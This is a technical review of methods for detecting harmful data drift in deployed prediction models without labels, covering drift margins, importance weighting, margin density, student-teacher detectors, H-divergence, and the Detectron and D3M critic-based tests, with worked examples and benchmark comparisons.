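A lower alarm threshold catches more damaging shifts but also triggers more unnecessary alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) note in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* that checking an alarm usually means paying people to label data. They estimate that labelling 0.5% of the roughly 500 million tweets posted each day would cost $50,000 a day. Frequent false alarms also make the experts who check them lose confidence in the monitor.

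More data makes this tradeoff easier as long as the margin is right. If the true change in the table's example is 3.5 points, the relevant-difference test detects it about 17% of the time with 10,000 cases and practically always with a million. Changes well below 3 points also stop causing alarms as the data grows, because random error shrinks and the result depends increasingly on the margin.

If the margin is wrong, more data makes the monitor's errors more consistent. Suppose a change of 2.5 points in this category already does damage. With a million cases, a test with a margin of 3 points will almost certainly miss it. The team can lower the margin, but then it will also receive an alarm for every harmless change of 2.5 points in the same feature.

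The three patient groups show why no margin on a typical input distance solves this. The table gives several measures of the two shifts. The last input measure is the largest relative change in any group's share. Du Pisanie and Visagie proposed it for credit scoring, with a limit that the bank sets according to how much it could lose.

| | Larger shift | Smaller shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Total variation distance** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
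| **PSI** | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| **Weighted effect size (du Pisanie and colleagues)** | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| **Largest relative change in a share** | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Change in risk** | none | +2.5 points |

By the usual PSI cut-offs, the harmless shift, at 0.44, is substantial and the harmful one, at 0.08, is not. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful shift also catches the harmless one. The same is true of total variation and the weighted effect size.

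The largest relative change is an exception. With a limit of 0.8, the harmful shift would trigger an alarm and the harmless one would not, because this measure gives great weight to small groups and the group with the high error rate happens to be small. This result depends on the model. Suppose the hospital replaces it with one that errs on 30% of group 2 and 5% of the other groups, which makes the source risk 15%. With the same limit, the larger shift now raises the risk to 22.5% without triggering an alarm, while the smaller shift triggers one even though it lowers the risk to 13.75%.

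Sethi and Kantardzic likewise illustrate two classifiers that undergo the same input shift, which badly harms one and leaves the other unharmed. The distance between the old and new inputs is the same in both cases, so no single margin on that distance can be right for both classifiers.

Grouping the cases by error rate would avoid the problem. If the hospital using the original model merged groups 1 and 2, the PSI would be zero for the harmless shift and still 0.08 for the harmful one. But the hospital would need to know each group's error rate, and the grouping works only while those rates stay the same.

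The margin should therefore apply to the risk, as it does in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. A tolerance of 2 points on the error rate means the same thing for every model and every kind of shift, and the people affected by the errors can discuss whether it is acceptable. A PSI of 0.25 is much harder to interpret or to judge as acceptable.

Testing the risk directly sometimes requires many known outcomes. Suppose the hospital knows that its source risk is 7.5%, and the harmful shift raises that risk to 10%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift in a single test at the 5% level. With a tolerance of 2 points, the shift exceeds the limit by only half a point, and the hospital needs about 21,600 patients with known outcomes. With a tolerance of 1 point, it needs about 2,250.

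## Does it help to weigh drift by what the model uses?

A monitor that tests 200 features usually gives them all equal weight, even if the model hardly uses most of them. An obvious improvement is to give less weight to changes in features that have little effect on the predictions.

For a model that computes a linear score, simple arithmetic gives the right discount. If the score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … , then

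change in mean score = Σ aⱼ × (change in the mean of xⱼ)

Suppose two features have coefficients of 2 and 0.1, and their means rise by 0.05 and 1.0. Each change raises the mean score by 0.1. But if both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an unweighted measure such as PSI with fine bins is about 400 times larger for the second feature (1.0) than for the first (0.0025).

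Small changes in features can also add up or cancel out in a model's score. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, simulated 100 features whose means all rose by 0.01 standard deviations. With 87,900 cases, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the separate features detected the shift in all 100 runs. If a model adds up the features with coefficients of 0.1, its score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. If half the coefficients are −0.1 instead, the mean score does not change, but the feature tests give the same result for both models.

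### Importance-weighted drift

The simplest weighted measure computes a distance dⱼ for each feature, multiplies it by an importance wⱼ, and adds up the products. The importance can be the size of the feature's coefficient or the loss of accuracy when someone shuffles the feature's values.

The right weights depend on how drift is measured. The PSI grows with the square of a small change in the mean, so weighting it by the model's coefficients doesn't correct for the squaring. If two features have PSIs of 0.0025 and 1 and coefficients of 2 and 0.1, the weighted values are 0.005 and 0.1, and the second is still 20 times larger. Weighting by the squared coefficients gives 0.01 for both. The weighted sum also ignores direction, so it shows drift even when two changes cancel out in the model's score.

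Sethi and Kantardzic provide some evidence that drift does more harm when it affects important features. They ranked the features of six datasets by how informative each was about the outcome, then swapped values between features for the cases of one class. Swapping the top quarter of the features lowered accuracy by 9 to 40 percentage points, while swapping the bottom quarter never changed it by more than 2. But altering informative features in only one class breaks their link with the outcome, so the design itself ties harm to importance. The experiment also tests the effect of the changes, not a drift measure weighted by importance.

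### Shifts in explanations

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares how the model arrives at its predictions on source and target data. It uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where aⱼ is the feature's coefficient, xⱼ is its value and μⱼ is its mean.

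The detector computes these values for held-out source cases and for target cases, then trains a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the regression cannot separate them, and a higher one signals a shift. The regression's coefficients show which features are responsible.

In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues moved the mean of an irrelevant feature by one standard deviation, with 50,000 cases in each sample. The feature's distribution changed, but the predictions and Shapley values did not. In another, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and they raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on each feature detected no shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. However, the relationship between the features and the outcome had not changed, so a model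 that had learned it well would lose little accuracy, and the shift detected through the Shapley values was probably benign.

The method also gives less protection than it seems to against alarms about features the model barely uses. In the example with coefficients of 2 and 0.1, each Shapley value is a rescaled feature, and logistic regression can undo the rescaling. The best linear classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on both the raw features and the Shapley values, almost entirely because of the feature with the 0.1 coefficient, but only 0.53 on the model's scores. Drift in a feature with a small coefficient therefore triggers the detector almost as easily as drift in one with a large coefficient. Only a coefficient of exactly zero removes a feature, and ordinary linear regression rarely produces one. Comparing the average size of the Shapley values would preserve the weighting that the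 classifier removes.

Any shift in the distribution of predictions also shifts the distribution of Shapley values, because the values add up to the prediction. But the Shapley values can shift even when the distribution of predictions stays the same. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, the Shapley values shift but the predictions keep the same distribution. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the example and specifies that the outcome is still the sum of the two features, so the model stays as accurate as before and the alarm is for a benign shift. A decision tree trained on the original ranges would do badly on the swapped data, because it would treat any value outside a feature's original range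 like one at the edge of that range.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 California census data to predict whether a person commutes for more than 20 minutes, then applied the detector to 2018 data. California had shifted least and Puerto Rico most, and citizenship status was the main reason for Puerto Rico's shift. An engineer can use this result to see where the inputs the model relies on have changed and which variable to check first, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong in Puerto Rico.

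### Margin density

Sethi and Kantardzic's method, MD3, is more closely tied to error. It tracks the margin density, the share of inputs in the region where the classifier is uncertain. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest gap it can find, this region is the gap. For other classifiers, they train 20 decision trees, each on a random half of the features, and count an input as uncertain if the two classes' average probabilities differ by 0.5 or less.

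If the error rate is a in the uncertain region and b elsewhere, then

risk = b + (a − b) × margin density

As long as a and b stay the same, the risk rises and falls with the margin density. Suppose the uncertain region is the third patient group from the earlier example, which has an error rate of 30%. The harmless shift leaves the margin density at 10%, and the harmful one doubles it.

MD3 updates the margin density with each new case and raises an alarm if it moves more than two standard deviations from its usual level, in either direction. It then requests a batch of labels and retrains the model only if they confirm a significant loss of accuracy.

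Sethi and Kantardzic compared MD3 with a detector that averages the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two histograms, over all features. When only the least informative features changed, the Hellinger detector raised 12 alarms across the six datasets and MD3 raised none. When the most informative features changed, both detected every drift, but the Hellinger detector also raised six unnecessary alarms and MD3 raised one. On four real streams of spam, phishing and network attacks, labels did not confirm seven of the Hellinger detector's alarms and two of MD3's. MD3 required labels for about 11% of these streams, compared with 19% for the Hellinger detector.

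This is good evidence that MD3 avoids needless alarms, though it comes from few streams and a comparison with only one feature-based detector. Both detectors used a threshold of two standard deviations, which does not guarantee the same false alarm rate. On the phishing data, however, MD3 found only one confirmed drift while the Hellinger detector found two, and accuracy was 1 to 2 points lower with MD3. On the Covertype forest data, the two versions of MD3 signalled 18 and 22 drifts and the Hellinger detector signalled 25, so MD3's advantage was small.

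Their simulations show when margin density and error stop changing together. The table gives results for a support vector machine. Changes in error and margin density are in percentage points, and the Hellinger distance is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Simulated shift | Change in error | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One feature drifts across the class boundary** | +19 | +43 | 0.33 |
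| **Cases move away from the boundary** | 0 | −4 | 0.58 |
| **Cases move the same distance towards it** | +5 | +42 | 0.58 |
| **An irrelevant feature changes** | 0 | +2 | 0.27 |
| **All features change drastically** | +50 | −5 | 0.69 |
| **Tightly packed classes move** | +41 | −72 | 0.82 |

The second and third rows show why MD3 is useful, since the Hellinger distance is the same for both. In the fifth row, half the cases become errors but the margin density barely changes, because the cases fall where the classifier is confident but wrong. In the formula, this is a rise in b. The last row shows why MD3 also has to react to a fall in margin density, which the formula would count as an improvement.

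MD3 also needs a model that spreads its weight over many features. If only some of them drift, the features give conflicting evidence and more cases become uncertain. In a simulation with 15 relevant features, the margin density first changed when six had drifted, and the error rose when a seventh drifted. MD3 detected no drift in the phishing data when Sethi and Kantardzic used a logistic regression that drops most features.

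### The student-teacher detector

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, train a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. The student learns from the same training inputs, with the teacher's predictions in place of the true outcomes. In use, a sequential test tracks how often the two models disagree and raises an alarm if the rate increases. (The critics in the next section are instead trained to contradict the deployed model.)

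The method assumes that the student copies the teacher well on familiar inputs and worse on unfamiliar ones. Cerqueira and colleagues hypothesize that a change in how outcomes relate to inputs will also make the student copy less accurately. That can happen only if the inputs change too, since neither model's predictions depend on the new outcomes.

They tested ten methods on 19 data streams and retrained the model on recent labelled data after each alarm. The table shows the average rank of seven methods, where 1 is best.

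| Method | Quality of predictions | Fewest labels for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Never retrain** | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| **STUDD** | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| **Test on predictions, sliding reference data** | 6.58 | 4.34 |
| **Test on predictions, fixed reference data** | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| **Test on every feature** | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| **Retrain at regular intervals** | 4.16 | 9.24 |
| **Test on true errors** | 4.34 | 6.24 |

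Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that STUDD is conservative and saves labels. But among the six methods that do not use true errors, more retraining always went with better predictions, so we can learn little from the averages about whether STUDD's alarms came at the right moments. The test on true errors did not follow this pattern. It predicted almost as well as regular retraining with far fewer retraining labels, not counting the labels it needs for monitoring.

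On a stream of insect recordings with an artificial sudden change, STUDD matched the test on true errors in accuracy and in the number of labels used for retraining. On the version without the artificial change, STUDD raised no alarm and did better than the feature tests, which kept triggering retraining. STUDD also raised no alarm on a bike rental stream, but the model was barely better than chance, and the methods that retrained it did much better.

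### H-divergence

Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, compare distributions by the decisions they call for. The user specifies a set of possible actions and a loss. Let H(p) be the lowest expected loss that any single action can achieve on distribution p. The basic version of the H-divergence between p and q is

D = H(½p + ½q) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

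This is the extra loss from using one action for both distributions instead of the best action for each. In one application, p is the weather of 1981–1999, q is the weather of 2000–2019, and an action is a choice of crop, so a change in the weather counts only if it changes which crop is best to plant.

The method is a powerful two-sample test. On an MNIST benchmark with 200 images in each sample, it detected the difference every time, while the best of six competing tests did so 56% of the time. But this result doesn't measure how well the method ignores harmless differences.

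For a monitor, the actions could be all the classifiers of some type, with the error rate as the loss. The H-divergence then shows whether separate models would do better than a shared one, which helps with decisions about retraining, but it does not show whether the deployed model's risk has risen. In the earlier example with a quarter-circle boundary, the lowest possible error rises from 6.3% to 11.3%, but the same classifier is best for both distributions. Its error on an equal mixture is 8.8%, the average of the two best errors, so D is zero.

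Another version subtracts the smaller of H(p) and H(q) instead of their average. It gives 2.5 points here, and would give the same if the error had fallen from 11.3% to 6.3%. Zhao and colleagues state that every version is zero when both distributions share a best action, but their proof does not cover this version.

Zhao and Cao (2023), in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, fit one model to the pooled data and take the absolute difference between its losses on the two samples. In the quarter-circle example, this gives the full 5 points. They argue that the H-divergence underestimates differences because it fits and evaluates a model on the same small sample, so overfitting lowers every loss. The R-divergence still evaluates a newly fitted model rather than the deployed one, and it ignores the direction of the change.

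Both measures need true outcomes from the target data if the loss is a classification error. Without outcomes, the user has to choose a loss that depends only on the inputs, such as how well a model can reconstruct an image, and the measures are then no longer tied to the deployed model's mistakes.

### Relevance to the prediction and relevance to the error

A feature is relevant to the prediction if changing it changes what the model predicts. It is relevant to the error if the model is wrong more often at some of the feature's values than at others. Importance weights and Shapley values measure relevance to the prediction, but the covariance formula for the change in risk involves only relevance to the error.

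Suppose a model predicts survival for every patient in a group. A severity marker is raised in 10% of them. Of the patients with a raised marker, 40% die, compared with 5% of the others. Survival is more likely either way, so the most accurate classifier can ignore the marker. Its error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. If the marker is later raised in 40% of the patients and nothing else changes, the error rate rises to 19%.

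No prediction changes, so the marker's importance weight and Shapley values stay at zero, and the margin density and the student's disagreement rate do not change. The basic H-divergence is also zero, because the same classifier is still best. An unweighted monitor would easily detect the shift, with a PSI of 0.54 for the marker.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is also common. In the earlier example of label shift between two well-separated classes, the share of cases that the model assigns to class 1 falls from 70% to 32%, almost exactly as it should. Any monitor of the predictions or the Shapley values would raise an alarm, even though the error rises by less than a point.

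A feature's importance can be hard to define when features are correlated. Suppose a model computes 2x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. Mougan and colleagues use versions of Shapley values that account for such correlations. If these are computed exactly, x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0.9x₂ because it helps to predict x₁. If a faulty sensor then raises x₂ by 1, its Shapley value rises by 0.9 and that of x₁ falls by 0.9, while the prediction stays the same. Versions that break the correlation give x₂ a value of zero, but they evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

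Weights computed from the source data can also become outdated. Suppose a model adds 3 points to a risk score if a patient's potassium is above a limit, which only one source patient in a thousand exceeds. If features are weighted by their average contribution to the score, potassium gets less than 1% of the weight of a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If a new laboratory device then reads too high and puts half the patients over the limit, the average score rises by 1.5 points, but the weighted measure almost ignores the change.

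Recomputing the Shapley values on the target data, as Mougan and colleagues do, is a good answer to the problem of outdated weights, and it would make the potassium readings stand out. Unnecessary alarms also matter less if each one only leads to a request for a small batch of labels, as in MD3. Requesting labels after an alarm does not help with the severity marker, because it raises no alarm.

On missed harm, Mougan and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance, and they argue that no method without labels can do so unless it makes further assumptions. Sethi and Kantardzic consider drastic changes in all features rare and would leave them to detectors of novel inputs. But a shift in the severity marker is an ordinary covariate shift, not a concept shift or a novel input, as long as the marker is among the recorded inputs. The unlabelled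 data then contain clear evidence of the shift, which the weighting discards.

A better reply is to monitor predicted probabilities rather than predicted classes. Suppose a model gives a 40% risk of death to patients with a raised marker and 5% to the others. If the share of patients with a raised marker grew from 10% to 40%, the model would still predict survival for everyone, but its average predicted risk would rise from 8.5% to 19%. This works only if the model uses the marker and gives accurate probabilities.

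A more direct solution is to weigh changes by the model's errors, as the covariance formula does. Applying the error rates from the source data, 40% and 5%, to the new mix of patients gives the correct error rate of 19% without any new outcomes, as long as those two rates stay the same. Some continuous tracking methods use learned error estimators, which extend this calculation to many features at once.

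## Can a second model trained to disagree expose a harmful shift?

Source error rates cannot help with kinds of patients that were absent from the source data. For these patients, a monitor can check whether the source data determine the correct prediction. If two models agree on the source data but disagree on new data, the source data do not determine the prediction where they disagree, and at least one of the models is wrong in each of those cases.

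Suppose a model predicts death from a single blood value. In the source data, every patient with a value below 3 survived, every patient above 5 died, and nobody had a value in between. The deployed model's cut-off is 4, but any cut-off from 3 to 5 fits the source data equally well. If 40% of the target patients have values between 3 and 5, a second model with a cut-off at 3 and a third with a cut-off at 5 together disagree with the deployed model on all of them. If the target patients' values instead move from below 2 to between 2 and 3, a two-sample test detects a large shift, but every cut-off that fits the source data gives the same predictions for them as the deployed model.

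A critic is a second model trained to agree with the deployed model on source data and contradict it on target data. A successful critic shows that the source data do not support the deployed model's predictions on the target data, but those predictions may still be right. For example, if the true cut-off is 4, the deployed model is right about all the disputed patients and the shift is benign.

### PQ learning

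The theory behind critics comes from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. They call it PQ learning, where P is the source distribution and Q the target distribution. The learner receives n labelled source cases and n unlabelled target cases. It produces a classifier h that may reject an input, meaning that it declines to make a prediction. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

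share of source inputs rejected + share of target inputs accepted but misclassified ≤ ε

The definition limits rejections on the source data because no learner can be guaranteed to accept most target inputs, which may have nothing in common with the source data. The rejection rate on the target data can exceed the rate on the source data by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

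Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. It trains h on the labelled source data.
2. It looks for another classifier of the same type that contradicts h on as many target inputs as possible. Contradicting h on one source case costs slightly more than contradicting it on every target case could gain.
3. It rejects all inputs on which the two classifiers differ, then repeats the search on the remaining target inputs.
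4. It stops when no classifier can gain more than ε.

The proof uses the true labelling rule as a critic. Suppose this rule belongs to the class of classifiers that the algorithm searches, and the labels contain no noise. Then h fits the source data perfectly, so it agrees with the true rule on every source case. If h accepted and misclassified more than ε of the target cases, the true rule would disagree with it on all of these errors. The search would have found that rule, or a better critic, and would not have stopped.

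For new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of the source inputs, and accepts but misclassifies at most 2ε* of the target inputs, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. It is 10 for linear classifiers with nine inputs. With δ = 5% and 10,000 cases on each side, the limit on target errors is 57%, which is too high to be useful. With a million cases it is about 7%.

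Every target error is on either a rejected or an accepted input, so the error of h on all target inputs is at most the rejected share plus 2ε*. Few rejections therefore mean few errors, but many rejections don't imply many errors, because h may be correct on every rejected input.

It also requires the labelling rule to stay the same, so it does not cover concept shift. Noise weakens it considerably. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier gets a fraction η of cases wrong, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%.

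### How the Detectron trains its critics

Ginsberg and colleagues turned Rejectron into the Detectron, a practical test for harmful covariate shift. Rejectron handles only two classes and has no protection against overfitting. It also repeats every source case n + 1 times to penalise disagreements on source data heavily. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, which would become about 2.5 billion training examples.

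The Detectron's critics use the same type of model and the same training algorithm as the deployed model. On source cases they minimize the ordinary cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability they give to the true class. On target cases they minimize the disagreement cross-entropy:

−(1/(N − 1)) × Σ ln p_c

where N is the number of classes, p_c is the critic's probability for class c, and the sum runs over all classes except the one that the deployed model predicts. The loss is lowest when the critic gives that class a probability of zero and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With two classes, this is the same as training on the opposite label. Simply maximizing the ordinary cross-entropy would be unstable, because it has no upper limit. With three or more classes, however, the new loss can favour a hesitant agreement over a confident contradiction.

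The total loss is the source losses plus the target losses multiplied by a weight λ. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ = 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of target cases. They justify this with a counting argument in which a critic earns 1 point for each source case it gets right and λ points for each target case it disputes. With 50 target cases, λ is 1/51, so disputing all of them earns 50/51 of a point, less than the critic earns for getting one source case right.

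This argument is based on whether answers are right or wrong, but training adjusts probabilities. Training can still lower the critic's confidence slightly on many source cases to make it disagree on target cases. Training therefore also stops if the critic's performance on held-out source data falls by more than 5 points.

Decision trees and similar models can't minimize such a loss by gradient descent, so the method trains them on relabeled data instead. It copies each target case N − 1 times, gives each copy a different one of the labels the deployed model did not predict, and weights each copy by 1/(N − 1).

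### From disagreement to an alarm

A single critic may disagree with the deployed model in only one way, so the Detectron trains up to five critics in sequence. Each new critic trains only on the target cases where every earlier critic agreed with the deployed model. The disagreement rate is the share of target cases where at least one critic disagrees with the deployed model.

Ginsberg and colleagues considered training the critics on half of the target cases and counting disagreements on the other half. This test is valid, but it leaves too little data when the whole sample has 10 or 20 cases, so the researchers count disagreements on the same cases they used to train the critics. Critics can memorize some of these cases, so the disagreement rate is well above zero even without a shift.

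The test corrects for this by comparing the target sample with unchanged data. In each of 100 calibration rounds, it draws a fresh source sample of the same size as the target sample and trains critics to disagree on it in the same way. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the 100 disagreement rates. Because the threshold comes from only 100 rounds, the actual false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 8% instead of 5%.

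A second version replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. For each case, it averages the probabilities from the deployed model and all the critics, then computes the entropy of the average. When the critics contradict the deployed model, the average is spread over several classes and the entropy is high. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the entropies of the target cases with those from the calibration rounds. The method raises an alarm if the p-value is lower than 95% of the p-values from unchanged data.

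### Power on three harmful shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on three shifts that clearly reduced performance:

- CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs, collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, in which the model looks for cancer. Accuracy fell from 93% at three hospitals to 81% at another.
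- The UCI Heart Disease data come from four places. A tree-based model built on patients from Cleveland and Hungary had an AUROC of 0.88 there and 0.70 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

The table shows how often each test detected the shift at the 5% level in 100 trials. The last column gives the highest detection rate among seven other tests, and the test that achieved it varies by row. The standard errors are at most about 5 percentage points.

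| Shift and number of target cases | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10.1, 10** | 37% | 35% | 33% (ensemble entropy) |
| **CIFAR-10.1, 20** | 54% | 56% | 52% (ensemble entropy) |
| **CIFAR-10.1, 50** | 83% | 92% | 74% (ensemble disagreement) |
| **Camelyon17, 10** | 97% | 97% | 42% (deep kernel test) |
| **Camelyon17, 20** | 100% | 100% | 62% (deep kernel test) |
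| **Camelyon17, 50** | 96% | 100% | 89% (Mahalanobis distance) |
| **Heart disease, 10** | 24% | 45% | 15% (classifier test, H-divergence) |
| **Heart disease, 20** | 57% | 88% | 51% (classifier test) |
| **Heart disease, 50** | 82% | 100% | 98% (classifier test) |

The ensemble tests use several copies of the model, trained from different random starts but not trained to disagree. The deep kernel test compares the source and target samples using features that a network learns for this purpose. The Mahalanobis test measures how far the deployed network's representations of the target sample lie from those of the source data. The classifier test trains a model on half of the target sample to tell source from target, then checks its accuracy on the other half.

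The gain is very large for Camelyon17 with 10 or 20 images, where the other tests miss many shifts. For CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, the lead over an ordinary ensemble is within the margin of error. With 50 heart patients, the plain classifier test nearly ties with the entropy version and clearly beats the disagreement version. Simple tests can therefore compete on small tabular problems once a few dozen cases are available, but they do much worse on photographs. The classifier test never detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift more than 4% of the time, and neither did H-divergence with 50 images, despite its success on MNIST with 200.

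In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the deployed model's accuracy on the images that no critic disputed rose as the number of critics grew from one to ten, so the critics were disputing many images that the model misclassified. The comparison in the table, however, includes no benign shifts.

### Critics that are too strong or too weak

A large neural network can memorize almost any small sample and so learn to contradict the deployed model on it. Ginsberg and colleagues trained critics on 100 images from CIFAR-10 and on 100 from CIFAR-10.1. The disagreement rate rose faster for CIFAR-10.1, and the gap was widest after about 50 training batches. With more training, both rates approached 100% and the gap disappeared. After only 10 batches, the test could separate the two datasets almost perfectly.

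They recommend stopping training before the critics disagree with the model on more than about half of the unchanged source cases. The disagreement rate depends on how long the critics train, so a rate of 40% does not mean that 40% of the predictions are doubtful. The rate has a clear meaning only when compared with the calibration rounds.

Whether critics can disagree also depends on the type of model. In a simulated example, the true border between two classes is a quadratic curve, and one set of target points lies close to the source data while another lies far from it. Among critics that fit the source data, linear ones cannot disagree on either set, quadratic ones can disagree only on the distant set, and cubic or higher-degree ones can disagree on both.

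A model class that is too simple can therefore hide harm. Ginsberg and colleagues reply that such models usually perform poorly on the source data too, so developers are unlikely to deploy them. The earlier example of a circle's centre and rim is an exception, because a straight line does well on its source data. Every line that does so puts the opposite side of the rim in the same class as the centre, so linear critics would make the same errors as the deployed model on those points.

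Very flexible critics have the opposite problem, because they can flag harmless shifts. Ginsberg notes that, with enough capacity, training a model to disagree on target data is the same as training it to tell target from source. Such a critic can agree with the deployed model on inputs that look like source data and disagree on all others. To prevent this, the Detectron starts each neural critic as a copy of the deployed network, trains it briefly, and uses the same data augmentation as in the original training. These precautions keep the critic close to what the deployed model has learned, but it may still respond to benign shifts.

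### D3M replaces retraining with sampling

The Detectron needs the source training data and has to train new critics for every target sample it checks. A hospital may be unable to store patient records with every deployed model, for legal or practical reasons. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a three-stage method, to avoid both storing the training data and training new critics for each sample.

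In the first stage, developers train a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a normal distribution for each class's score, where an ordinary last layer would produce a single number. The distribution is wider when the score is more uncertain. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.

The second stage measures how much disagreement is normal on held-out source inputs. For each input in a batch, D3M draws 5,000 sets of scores, converts each set into class probabilities, and samples a class from those probabilities. This gives 5,000 complete labelings of the batch. D3M calculates how often each labeling differs from the deployed model's predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.

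After deployment, D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of target inputs and raises an alarm if that maximum exceeds the chosen percentile of the 1,000 source values. This only requires running the inputs through the network, without training data, retraining or outcomes.

The method chooses classes at random because only the last layer varies, and the sampled scores would otherwise almost always lead to the same prediction as the deployed model's. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also use a temperature setting, which can make the probabilities more even and so increase disagreement.

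But this remedy changes what D3M measures. It draws each input's label independently, so a set of labels need not correspond to any single alternative model. At a temperature of 1, used for every dataset except Camelyon17, the probability that a drawn label contradicts the prediction is one minus the model's confidence in that prediction. The maximum disagreement rate therefore mainly reflects the model's average confidence. If the model is 90% confident about each of 50 inputs, the highest count among 5,000 sets of labels is usually about 14 disagreements, or 28%. At 80% confidence, it is about 21, or 42%.

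This makes D3M more like uncertainty monitors, such as margin density, than like the Detectron. It can detect the shift in the severity marker described earlier if the model's probabilities are accurate, but, like margin density, it misses harm if the model is confidently wrong about the new cases.

### What the guarantee covers

D3M's proofs apply to an idealized version that searches all models with low source error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They assume two classes, independent cases and a labelling rule that stays the same, so they do not cover concept shift.

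Under these assumptions, real deterioration must increase disagreement, as long as the model class includes the true labelling rule. That rule is an accurate model, and it disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target data if the deployed model is wrong more often there.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues' proof of the reverse claim, that more disagreement means more errors, relies on a condition that no shift can meet. They assume that the total variation distance between the source and deployment inputs is at most κ, and require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the limit on the source error. But two fixed models disagree on a fixed set of inputs, and a shift of at most κ cannot raise the probability of any set by more than κ. The proof therefore does not show that an alarm means a higher error rate.

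The guarantee against unnecessary alarms has a similar limitation. With enough source training data, the alarm rate on shifts that cause no deterioration is close to or below the significance level, but "no deterioration" here means that no accurate model contradicts the deployed one more often on the target data than on the source data. That condition is much stricter than an acceptable error rate. The blood-value example with a true cut-off of 4 does not meet it, even though the deployed model makes no errors.

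The number of target cases needed for detection grows with the complexity of the set of accurate models. It shrinks with the square of ξ − 2ε, where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement that any accurate model shows. Detection is therefore easier when the shift is larger or the deployed model is more accurate.

The idealized test can also miss a harmful shift, however much data it has, because it compares only the maximum disagreement on the source data with the maximum on the target data. Suppose one accurate model disagrees with the deployed model on 1% of source inputs and 8% of target inputs, while another disagrees on 10% of source inputs. If no accurate model disagrees on more than 8% of target inputs, the maximum falls from 10% to 8%. The probability of an alarm is then about as low as the significance level. A more accurate deployed model reduces this risk because other accurate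 models can disagree with it on fewer source inputs.

### D3M on benchmarks and hospital records

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on the same three benchmarks as the Detectron. The table gives the average detection rate and its standard deviation, in per cent, over ten training runs.

| Target cases | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart disease** | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 28 | 69 ± 33 | 93 ± 10 | 99 ± 1 |
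| **CIFAR-10.1** | 40 ± 10 | 45 ± 10 | 74 ± 12 | 91 ± 11 | 99 ± 1 |
| **Camelyon17** | 89 ± 20 | 93 ± 5 | 99 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

D3M works well with 200 cases, but its results vary greatly between runs when samples are small. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation is 33 points, so a hospital that trained the system once could get a good monitor or a very poor one.

The comparison with other methods also gives D3M an advantage. D3M ran at a 10% significance level, while the figures for its competitors match those that Ginsberg and colleagues had obtained at 5%. The comparison leaves out the entropy version of the Detectron, which detected the heart disease shift in 88% of trials with 20 patients, compared with 25% for D3M. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on the shifts being tested, which a user would not know in advance.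 They counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on source data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. A user can apply this check too, because it needs only source data.

The hospital experiment with the mortality model provides better evidence that D3M can avoid flagging a benign shift. It used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals in the GEMINI database. Each patient had about 900 features, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours. D3M checked patients in batches of 200.

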